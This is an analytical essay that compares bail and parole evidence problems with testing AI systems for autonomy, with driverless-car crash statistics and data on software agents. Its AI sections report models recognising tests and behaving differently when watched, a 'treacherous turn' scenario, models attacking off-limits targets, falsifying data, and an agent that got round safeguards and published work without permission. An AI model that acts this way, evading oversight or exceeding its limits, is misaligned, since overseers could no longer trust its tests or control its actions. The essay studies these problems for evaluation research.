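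Suppose 10 of the 20 fail. The estimated failure rate for all 400 is then 50 per cent, give or take about 22 points, so between about 112 and 288 of them would fail if released, and the rest are false positives. This narrows the range for the failure rate under universal release from 12 to 52 per cent down to about 23 to 41 per cent. The result also fits poorly with both of the courts that began this report, since the detained people would have failed at 20 per cent in the unskilled court and 75 per cent in the skilled one.

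| People released by lottery | Failures, if half would fail | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 22 points either way |
| 80 | 40 | 11 points either way |
| 200 | 100 | 7 points either way |

Halving the margin takes four times as many releases and causes four times as many failures. Dershowitz's suggestion of releasing a random half of the people judges wanted to hold would correspond to the last row. The first 20 releases are the most valuable, because they give a rough answer where there was none.

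A lottery across all 400 would pick only about five of the 100 people whom no judge ever releases, so the court would learn little about them. To learn more, it would have to draw all 20 from that group. Even then, 20 releases would be too few if the court is worried about a rare but terrible failure such as murder. If none of the 20 commits a murder, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the court would need about 300 releases without a murder.

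How much exploration is worthwhile also depends on how long the court will use what it learns. Ten extra failures may be justified if they improve decisions about thousands of later defendants, but not if the court is about to change its rules anyway. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), which studies the simple case where everyone's file looks the same, found that the best policy changes sharply depending on whether the decision-maker discounts future results. It also notes that using a fixed cut-off without exploring "may condemn future policies to suboptimality".

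### Whether courts may experiment with release

The obvious objection to a release lottery is that it puts strangers at risk. If ten of the 20 people fail, some of them may rob or injure someone who would have been safe if the court had followed its judges' advice. Researchers ask patients for consent before a medical trial, but a court can't ask future victims.

Supporters of a lottery can answer that detained people didn't consent either. If half of them would not have failed, the court is holding 200 people needlessly, and it keeps doing so because it refuses to find out. Holding them may not protect the public for long. Roodman (2020), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reviewed about three dozen studies and concluded that tougher sentences can reduce crime in the short run and cause offsetting harm later. These findings are uncertain, since he could re-examine the data for only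 eight of the studies and found serious methodological problems in seven. Still, a court that frees someone by lottery chooses to put a particular neighbourhood at risk, and residents may reasonably object that they were not the ones who benefited.

Judges could also object that a lottery requires them to release people they believe are dangerous. Doctors accept random treatment when they don't know which treatment is better, but a judge who detains everyone charged with some offence has no such doubt. The objection is strong when the judge has specific evidence, such as a threat against a named witness. It is much weaker when it rests on a general belief about a kind of defendant, because nobody has ever tested that belief.

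A lottery may seem unfair because it treats people with identical files differently, but defendants already face such luck when a rota sends one to a lenient judge and another to a strict one. A lottery can also be designed to leave no one worse off than they would have been without it. In California the draw could only shorten a man's term, and the control group served the terms the board had already set. Those men might still ask why the state kept them inside if it thought that men like them could safely leave.

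The case for experimenting is weaker if officials won't use the results. Berecochea and colleagues wrote in 1973 that prison terms in California were getting longer again and that the prospects for acting on their findings did not look promising. A state that exposes the public to extra risk to learn something should plan how it will respond to each possible result. Without a plan, the only justification for the extra crimes is that some prisoners got home sooner.

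Safeguards lower the risk, but some also reduce what a court can learn from a trial. A court can supervise the people it releases, but then it learns only how they behave under supervision. It can end the trial after a set number of failures. It can let judges remove anyone who alarms them, as California's parole board did with 972 men, but then the trial provides no outcomes for the people the court most needs to learn about. A court that wanted evidence on its never-released group would have to allow that veto only on specific evidence about the individual, record each use of it, and accept that some of the people it freed would do harm.

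## Good behaviour in prison and in AI tests as evidence

A court can learn how its never-released group would behave only by releasing some of them. An argument in three steps puts AI systems in a similar position:

1. Only what a system does with autonomy can show that it is safe with autonomy.
2. People will grant a system autonomy only after someone has shown this.
3. So they will never grant it.

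*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate 2021), a paper for the US Department of Defense, came close to this argument. Tate wrote that for the foreseeable future officials must either use systems whose trustworthiness they don't know or limit themselves to what they can prove. He compared them to early civil engineers, who often found it easier to build a bridge than to work out how much weight it would bear. But he thought testing could supply the evidence, provided that each regulator spelled out which claims it needed evidence for, so he accepted something like step 2 and rejected step 1.

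Step 2 depends on whether autonomy must be granted all at once and on who has to prove what. Step 1 is a claim about evidence, and criminologists have studied a version of it for decades.

### Conduct in custody

Parole boards want to know how a prisoner will behave after release, and they can read years of records on how that person behaved in prison. Researchers have generally found some link between the two, though many people have argued that there is none. Florida prisoners who broke prison rules were more likely to reoffend than similar prisoners who hadn't, especially if they had been violent, though this held only for adults. In the federal system, infractions in prison were related to trouble after release even among people who had seemed equally risky at first.

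Florida is a good place to study whether conduct in prison predicts reoffending. The state abolished parole for most new offences in 1983, so most of its prisoners leave when their sentences end, whether or not a parole board would have released them. Elsewhere, a board may hold back the people with the worst records, and those it releases despite a bad record probably have something else in their favour. Studies of parolees can therefore make conduct in prison look less predictive than it is.

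A disciplinary record can include an untidy living area as well as an assault, and it also reflects how staff responded. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Prisoners Who Are Sanctioned More Are More Likely to Re-Offend* describes a University of Cincinnati study in which prisoners who had received more formal punishments reoffended more one, two and three years after release. Some of this link may come from the punishments themselves, which can include segregation and removal from rehabilitation programmes and might make it harder to live outside prison.

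Even if behaviour in prison is linked to reoffending, it may not help a parole board much. Suppose that 40 of every 100 prisoners would reoffend if released, and that 30 of those 40 have clean records, as do 51 of the other 60. Then 37 per cent of the 81 people with clean records would reoffend, compared with 40 per cent of all prisoners and 53 per cent of the 19 with bad records. In this example the board learns something from a bad record but very little from a clean one, because most of the people who would reoffend also have clean records.

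People who would reoffend after release are still likely to behave well in prison. Officers watch them, and misconduct can delay their release by months, since boards read the records and many prisons shorten sentences for good behaviour. A clean record may mainly show that a prisoner wants to go home. Prisoners also lack opportunities for some crimes, such as stealing cars or threatening former partners. Prison records can also make people look more dangerous than they would be after release, because a crowded wing can provoke fights that they would never get into at home.

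Lack of opportunity matters most for crimes against people who are not in prison. Faust, Evans and Bazerman, in *Examining the Relationship between Prison Sexual Misconduct and Sexual Recidivism*, studied federal sex offenders. In the whole sample, sexual misconduct in prison was associated with re-arrest for any offence, but not with re-arrest for a sexual or violent offence. Among offenders with adult victims, it was associated with re-arrest for a sexual offence. Prisons hold no children, so a clean prison record is weaker evidence about a man whose victims were children.

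An AI system under test is in a similar position. People or monitoring programs check what it does, its developers can retrain it if it misbehaves, and it can't steal real money because the test environment contains no real bank accounts.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose evaluators think there is a 90 per cent chance that a system is safe, meaning that it would do no serious harm if it had autonomy. They give it a test that a safe system always passes, and it passes. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the new chance that the system is safe:

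P(safe | pass) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × p)

Here p is the chance that an unsafe system would also pass. If p is 95 per cent, a pass raises the chance that the system is safe from 90 to 90.5 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, a pass raises it to 98.9 per cent. So a pass is stronger evidence of safety when an unsafe system would be more likely to fail. In the parole example, the equivalent of p is 75 per cent, because 75 per cent of the people who would reoffend have clean records.

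More tests help only if each one gives the evaluators a new chance of catching an unsafe system.

| What an unsafe system would do | Chance it is safe after 1 pass | After 10 passes | After 100 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass each test with a 10% chance | 98.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Pass each test with a 95% chance | 90.5% | 93.8% | 99.9% |
| 95% chance that it recognises and passes every test, 5% chance that it fails the first | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

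In the last row, the first pass rules out an unsafe system that can't recognise tests, and the next 99 passes add no further evidence. An evaluator who sees only the passes can't tell which of the last two rows applies.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, which he called the "treacherous turn", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A sufficiently intelligent system with harmful goals would behave well while people could still shut it down, since good behaviour would be its best way of getting out of confinement, and would act on its real goals only once it was strong enough. For such a system p is 100 per cent, so the evaluators stay at 90 per cent however many tests they run.

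### Can AI systems tell when they are being tested?

People often behave differently when they are being tested. Tate mentions software that helped doctors find cancers on medical images in controlled experiments. In ordinary practice it raised costs without improving detection, and researchers attributed the difference to the doctors knowing they were in an experiment.

Bostrom's argument was a thought experiment, but researchers now measure evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 language models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether it seemed to come from a benchmark or from live service. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on the scale used for the electrocardiogram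 models, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on which model wrote the session being judged, which accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings of real sessions. Every judge tended to rate sessions written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use.

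Other evaluators look for unprompted remarks about being tested in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, includes results from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo found mentions of being tested in Astra's reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the very high setting. Apollo had only three days and saw little misbehaviour, but it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. An unsafe system that recognised the tests would probably have produced low rates too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes another case, in which an outside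 evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often.

Counting how often a system remarks that it is being tested will miss a system that recognises a test and doesn't mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When the institute asked them after each session, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 per cent. Unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so anyone counting only those would have thought the models were recognising fewer tests.

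Newer models do not always make fewer remarks about being tested. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that such remarks were significantly more common than in earlier models. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5's rates of test awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Recognising a test would not matter if systems behaved the same way in tests as in real use. Researchers check this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern of activity inside a model while it works. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), by Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem, steered patterns linked to test awareness in several models. This changed how often the models complied with harmful requests and went along with stereotypes. The size and direction of the effect varied between models.

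Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, weakening the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. This might mean that the model behaves worse when it believes a situation is real. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also wonder this in real use. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a stronger pattern in the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, where weakening the model's features for fake or suspicious content greatly reduced its remarks about being tested and increased its misaligned behaviour.

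However, Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and co-authors that found at most small effects. They inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models (models anyone can download), or deleted such remarks, and compared the answers. Perhaps the remarks have little influence on what a model does, even if recognising the test does influence it.

A failed test can mislead evaluators too. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes after spotting actual inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly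 identifies as fake, these failures are much weaker evidence about how it would behave in the real world. But the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

### Copies, replays and disguised tests

A parole board can release a prisoner at the age of 33 only once, but evaluators can run an AI model thousands of times from the same starting point. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, so the true rate in that setting is probably below 0.015 per cent. The imaginary court would have needed about 300 releases just to show that a rate was below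 1 per cent, and the public would have borne the risk.

Evaluators can also use copies of a model to change one thing at a time, for example by giving it the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. They can restore the model to its earlier state afterwards, whereas a year in jail may permanently change how a defendant behaves. But 20,000 runs of one model are more like 20,000 observations of one prisoner than observations of 20,000 prisoners. If the model recognises the test setting once, it may recognise it nearly every time.

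One answer is to make the test setting as realistic as possible. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had Astra redo only the last turn of each conversation. Another AI model imitated the responses of the tools Astra tried to use. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

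To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol the real and replayed versions of each session and asked which was real. Sol chose Astra's replay 42.6 per cent of the time, quite close to the 50 per cent expected if it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the replays. The rate was 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which several other models had produced. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

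This is better evidence than an ordinary benchmark provides, but OpenAI could replay only the kinds of tasks that its staff had already given to earlier models. If nobody has ever let a model run a company's finances for a month, there are no such sessions to replay. The method would also be unlikely to reveal misconduct that takes many turns to develop, because Astra redid only the last turn.

Evaluators can also disguise a test by planting a temptation. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises, in which the model must extract a secret string of text from a target it is allowed to attack. It planted another string in nearby infrastructure that was off limits. At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits infrastructure 55.4 per cent of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the real exercise 1.3 per cent of the time.

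Sol's failures make Astra's clean result more informative, because they show that the test can catch a model that would misbehave. If an unsafe Astra acted like Sol, it would pass a single run about 45 per cent of the time and ten runs in a row about three times in 10,000. But an unsafe Astra that recognised the trap would pass every time. The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the set-up was probably easy to recognise, and notes that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. According to OpenAI, this reasoning seemed to be mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which a model could wonder about without noticing the planted string. OpenAI cautions that zero attacks in this test is limited evidence about other tasks.

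It may be hard to make tests that models don't recognise. In *EvalDetectBench*, leading models rated many standard benchmarks as very likely to be tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open-weight models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked, so adding convincing names and email addresses to an implausible request would probably do little. It also found that removing "metacognitive" instructions, which prompt a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated the awareness even in capable models. Removing them is easy, but it makes the test less representative if models in real use receive such instructions. Li and colleagues built tests from real conversations by having models rewrite up to the last nine messages, but traces of the original model still affected how test-like the sessions looked.

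### Looking inside the model

If evaluators could tell which tests a system had recognised, they could count only its passes on the others. Suppose an unsafe system recognises nine tests in ten and passes all of them, but passes only one in ten of the tests it doesn't recognise. It passes 91 per cent overall, so a pass raises the chance that a system is safe only from 90 to 90.8 per cent. With a perfect detector of recognition, a single pass on an unrecognised test would raise the chance to 98.9 per cent, provided that safe systems recognise tests equally often. If the detector guessed at random, a pass on a test it marked as unrecognised would raise the chance only to 90.8 per cent.

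The simplest detector is a linear probe, a small classifier that works from a model's internal activity instead of its words. Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open-weight models and found that each could separate benchmark questions from real conversations, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. But a probe might detect only that a question looks like a benchmark question, not that the model has recognised a test. The models also rarely mentioned being tested, and when they did, it was seldom on the prompts that the probes had rated most test-like. However, strengthening the pattern of activity that the probe had found made three of the models mention testing more often, so the pattern seems to be connected in some way with awareness.

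*Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal analysis found signs that the model suspected it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The true figure could be higher or lower, because nobody has an independent record of when the model recognised a test.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such a record. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on about 164,000 invented documents about AI models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it not to mention tests in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam, 14.8 per cent of answers to real users' messages and 5 per cent of answers to a set of harmful requests used as a safety test. When the researchers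 told the model that it was being evaluated, the figure for the harmful requests rose to 94.3 per cent. So the symbol seems to follow the model's recognition of a test, although the model mostly recognises exam questions when it isn't told.

The researchers then looked for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity before the symbol appeared. They tried ten probes, 22 versions of a method that translates internal activity into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's activity. None reliably predicted which answers would contain the symbol. These detectors may have fit the retrained model poorly, since the researchers had built them on the original. But this was an easy case in some respects, because the model relied on conspicuous clues.

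Attempts to assess prisoners' minds have not gone well either. The psychiatrists who examined New York felony defendants predicted violence no better than chance. But with AI, unlike with defendants, researchers can test their methods on a model they have built with a known hidden state.

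## The record of AI systems given autonomy in steps

A company can let an AI system act alone on a few tasks where mistakes do little harm, watch what happens, and then decide whether to allow more. Prisons do something similar when they let a prisoner out for the day before deciding on parole. The second step of the argument, that people will grant a system autonomy only after someone has shown it to be safe, therefore rules out autonomy permanently only if people must grant it all at once. The makers of driverless cars and software agents have granted autonomy gradually for years, which has left a record to examine.

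### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect another, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 per cent. Any higher failure rate would make the clean record less likely still. For large n, the answer is close to:

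upper limit = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs the limit is 1 per cent, because a system with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the system then needs about 470 runs in total to support the claim that its failure rate is below 1 per cent.

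The rule of three also works for miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes how far its cars have driven without a human driver and the crashes they have had. By June 2026 they had driven 67.1 million such miles in Los Angeles without a crash that seriously injured or killed anyone. Waymo lists this as a 100 per cent reduction compared with human drivers. Under the rule, the rate is probably below 0.045 such crashes per million miles. The human rate on comparable streets is 0.15, so the reduction is probably at least 70 per cent.

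Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in Atlanta too, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. The upper limit on their rate of serious crashes is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would average about two serious crashes over that distance, and would have none about one time in seven. The Atlanta record therefore doesn't yet show that the cars have a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers there.

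### RAND's estimate of the miles needed

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this arithmetic to road deaths. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public started using the cars.

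Ten years later, Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance for driverless cars. So Waymo drove roughly a third of its miles in the first half of 2026. It could drive this far only because regulators had let it carry passengers before it had the evidence that RAND's calculation called for.

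The evidence on deaths is still incomplete. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them as a separate category. RAND's requirement of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. RAND also used a national rate that included motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

### What a safety driver's takeover hides

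Before Waymo ran cars with nobody in the driver's seat, it had a trained operator sit there to watch the car and take over if something looked dangerous. When an operator takes over, nobody sees whether the car would have crashed, just as nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. Operators intervene most where they expect trouble, so outcomes are missing most often in those situations.

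Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company filled the gap for 6.1 million miles that its cars drove with operators around Phoenix in 2019. For each takeover, engineers simulated the next few seconds:

1. They gave the car's software its position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover, and let it drive on in simulation.
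2. They checked whether the simulated car ever occupied the same space as another road user had in reality.
3. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would have reacted.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated how severe the collision would have been.

The third step prevents false alarms. Suppose the Waymo starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and keeps driving. The car behind never had to brake, so a simulation that replayed its path would show it hitting the slowing Waymo, even though a real driver would probably have braked.

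The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users, including one during 65,000 driverless miles, and the simulations added 29 more. Eight of the 47 were severe enough that an airbag fired or would have fired. Five of those eight were simulated, so a count of only the actual contacts would have left them out.

More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which implies at least 29,000 takeovers. If the simulation wrongly showed no contact in just one in a thousand of them, it missed as many contacts as it found. The most likely source of error is the model of other people's reactions, which gave one response to each situation, although real drivers vary in how quickly they notice things. Schwall and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". A second Waymo paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*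 (2020), says that neither simulation nor road driving is enough on its own.

Even so, this is a much better way to fill in missing outcomes than a court has, because the engineers had to predict only a few seconds of movement.

The simulations mattered because the first 65,000 driverless miles could show very little about safety. At the rate Waymo now uses for human drivers in Phoenix, people would have had about 0.13 injury crashes over that distance, so even a dangerous car might have had none. The case for removing the operator came mostly from the simulations and the 6.1 million supervised miles, both of which are evidence from partial autonomy.

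### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

The crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers are difficult to compare because companies have had to report even very minor contacts, while people often don't report small crashes. One solution is to compare only crashes that are hard to overlook, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag.

Waymo's own researchers wrote *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Waymo's rates were significantly lower than human rates for crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. Its rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the eleven crash types studied.

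Robotaxis operate late at night, when human crash rates are highest. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, accounts for this using 127 million miles of driving to September 2025. It estimates that people driving in the same places at the same hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | 95% interval |
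| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* | 56.7 million | Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 96% | 87–99% |
| Same study | 56.7 million | Airbag fired, between vehicles at an intersection | 91% | 76–98% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Any injury | 82% | 77–88% |
| Same study | 127 million | Airbag fired | 86% | 80–93% |
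| Same study | 127 million | Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78–100% |

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person might have reported about 22 per cent of them to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often. The paper is a preprint submitted to a journal, and its central measure depends on the researchers' judgement.

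The results vary by city. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, and suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable may explain the low San Francisco figure. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes there. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than the human rate.

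Insurance claims don't depend on what people report to the police. A study of 25.3 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can get hurt in a collision. This probably lowers the injury rate a little, but an airbag fires whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. The methods give different estimates of the benefit, but it would be hard to explain all the results if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers on the same streets.

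This is little evidence about other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often any company's cars crash. Teoh and colleagues note that single crashes were enough to shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise. The good record therefore comes from a company whose programme lasted long enough to build one.

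### How much autonomy people give software agents

A software agent is an AI system that can use tools, for example to run code or send messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve each action by default. The user can turn on automatic approval, which gives the agent autonomy in the sense used here. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often users turn it on. It also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

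People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

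The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. They didn't suddenly get longer when new models came out, which suggests that the growth reflected more trust or more ambitious tasks as well as better models. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

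Users don't wait for proof before granting autonomy, but extend it as they gain experience. However, the rise from 20 to 40 per cent in the share who approve everything automatically doesn't prove that individual users became more trusting, because people who have bad experiences may leave. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users approve everything automatically and the other 80 check each step. If 50 of the 80 leave and nobody else does, 20 of the remaining 50 approve automatically, so the share rises to 40 per cent without anyone changing their habits.

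When a user interrupts an agent, no one sees what would have happened if it had continued, just as when a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car. Manual approval hides less than detention does, because the log records what the agent proposed even when the user rejects it. The proposals are still imperfect evidence of how the agent would act unchecked, since it may propose different actions when it expects a person to check each step.

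### A deployment paused and restored

Companies can also take autonomy back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and it behaved in ways the company's tests had not revealed. It got round technical restrictions, and when a safeguard blocked one approach, it looked for another. Some of its steps looked harmless on their own, and only the whole sequence showed that it was working towards something nobody had authorised.

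OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can stop it. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In July 2026 it reported that it had restored limited access several weeks earlier and had seen no serious circumvention since.

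This is the clearest case of an AI developer granting autonomy, withdrawing it and granting it again based on a record. It also supports part of the first step in the argument, because the earlier tests missed failures that appeared once people used the model for real work. But OpenAI published no failure rates, it judged the severity itself, and a model may act differently when someone replays a situation. Several quiet weeks under monitoring are also weak evidence of how the model would behave unmonitored.

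OpenAI also could not fully undo the effects of the first attempt. The model had published some of its work outside the company without permission. OpenAI quickly withdrew the work, but outsiders had already seen and used it. The harm was small in this case, but a company that plans to reverse a bad step has to ask which consequences it could reverse.

A model that its developer holds back leaves no such record. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The decision may have been right, but if the tests were too strict, public use will never reveal it, just as a court never learns which people it detained unnecessarily.

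### The safest tasks come first

People who grant autonomy in steps usually start with the tasks they think safest. This is sensible, but it means the observed outcomes come from the easiest cases, so the selective labels problem recurs at every step.

Waymo's cars around Phoenix in 2019 and 2020 drove only on roads with limits of up to 45 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or dust storms. The IIHS study found no driverless driving on motorways from 2021 to 2024, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that such roads account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. According to Quartz (2026), the cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo says that none of its current cities gets appreciable snow. Its 270 million miles therefore provide no direct evidence about how a driverless car would perform on an icy mountain road, just as outcomes among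 released people provide none about a group that was never released.

The evidence on software agents is also weakest for the actions that matter most. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, seemed to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even if all of these had gone well, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their failure rate at about one in 2,700. If all the reversible actions had gone well, their limit would be about one in 330,000. The sample is even weaker evidence about autonomy, because a person seemed to be involved in about 73 per cent of all actions, though that figure is probably too high.

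People don't always give AI systems autonomy on the easiest work first, though. Some human involvement was visible in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones. Anthropic thinks this is probably because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. If so, AI systems get autonomy on some difficult tasks because checking the work is tedious, rather than because anyone has decided that the tasks are safe.

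Small steps still reduce the problem. A court that releases the 600 people it thinks safest out of 1,000 knows little about how the other 400 would behave. If it then releases the next 50, it can use their outcomes to make a better guess about the 50 after them. Each guess is about people the court thinks are only slightly riskier than those already released, so it is more reliable than a single guess about all 400. But the court is still using safer cases to predict riskier ones, so it will not foresee a sudden rise in danger before the step where it happens.

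### When a new version replaces the old one

An AI system's software may change from one month to the next, while a person released on parole stays much the same. Waymo's safety figures combine the miles of many software and hardware versions. The company says that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that it evaluates each new release separately before putting it on the road.

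Waymo's cars currently drive at least 3.5 million miles a week. If one software version drove all of those miles without a serious-injury crash, it would take about a month to show that its rate of such crashes was below the human rate. Showing the same for deaths by RAND's standard would take a year and a half without a death. A company that updates its software every few months would never have a complete record on deaths for the version on the road.

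Insurers have a method for combining an old record with a new one, which they call credibility. In its textbook form, the estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = Z × new record + (1 − Z) × earlier estimate, where Z = n ÷ (n + k)

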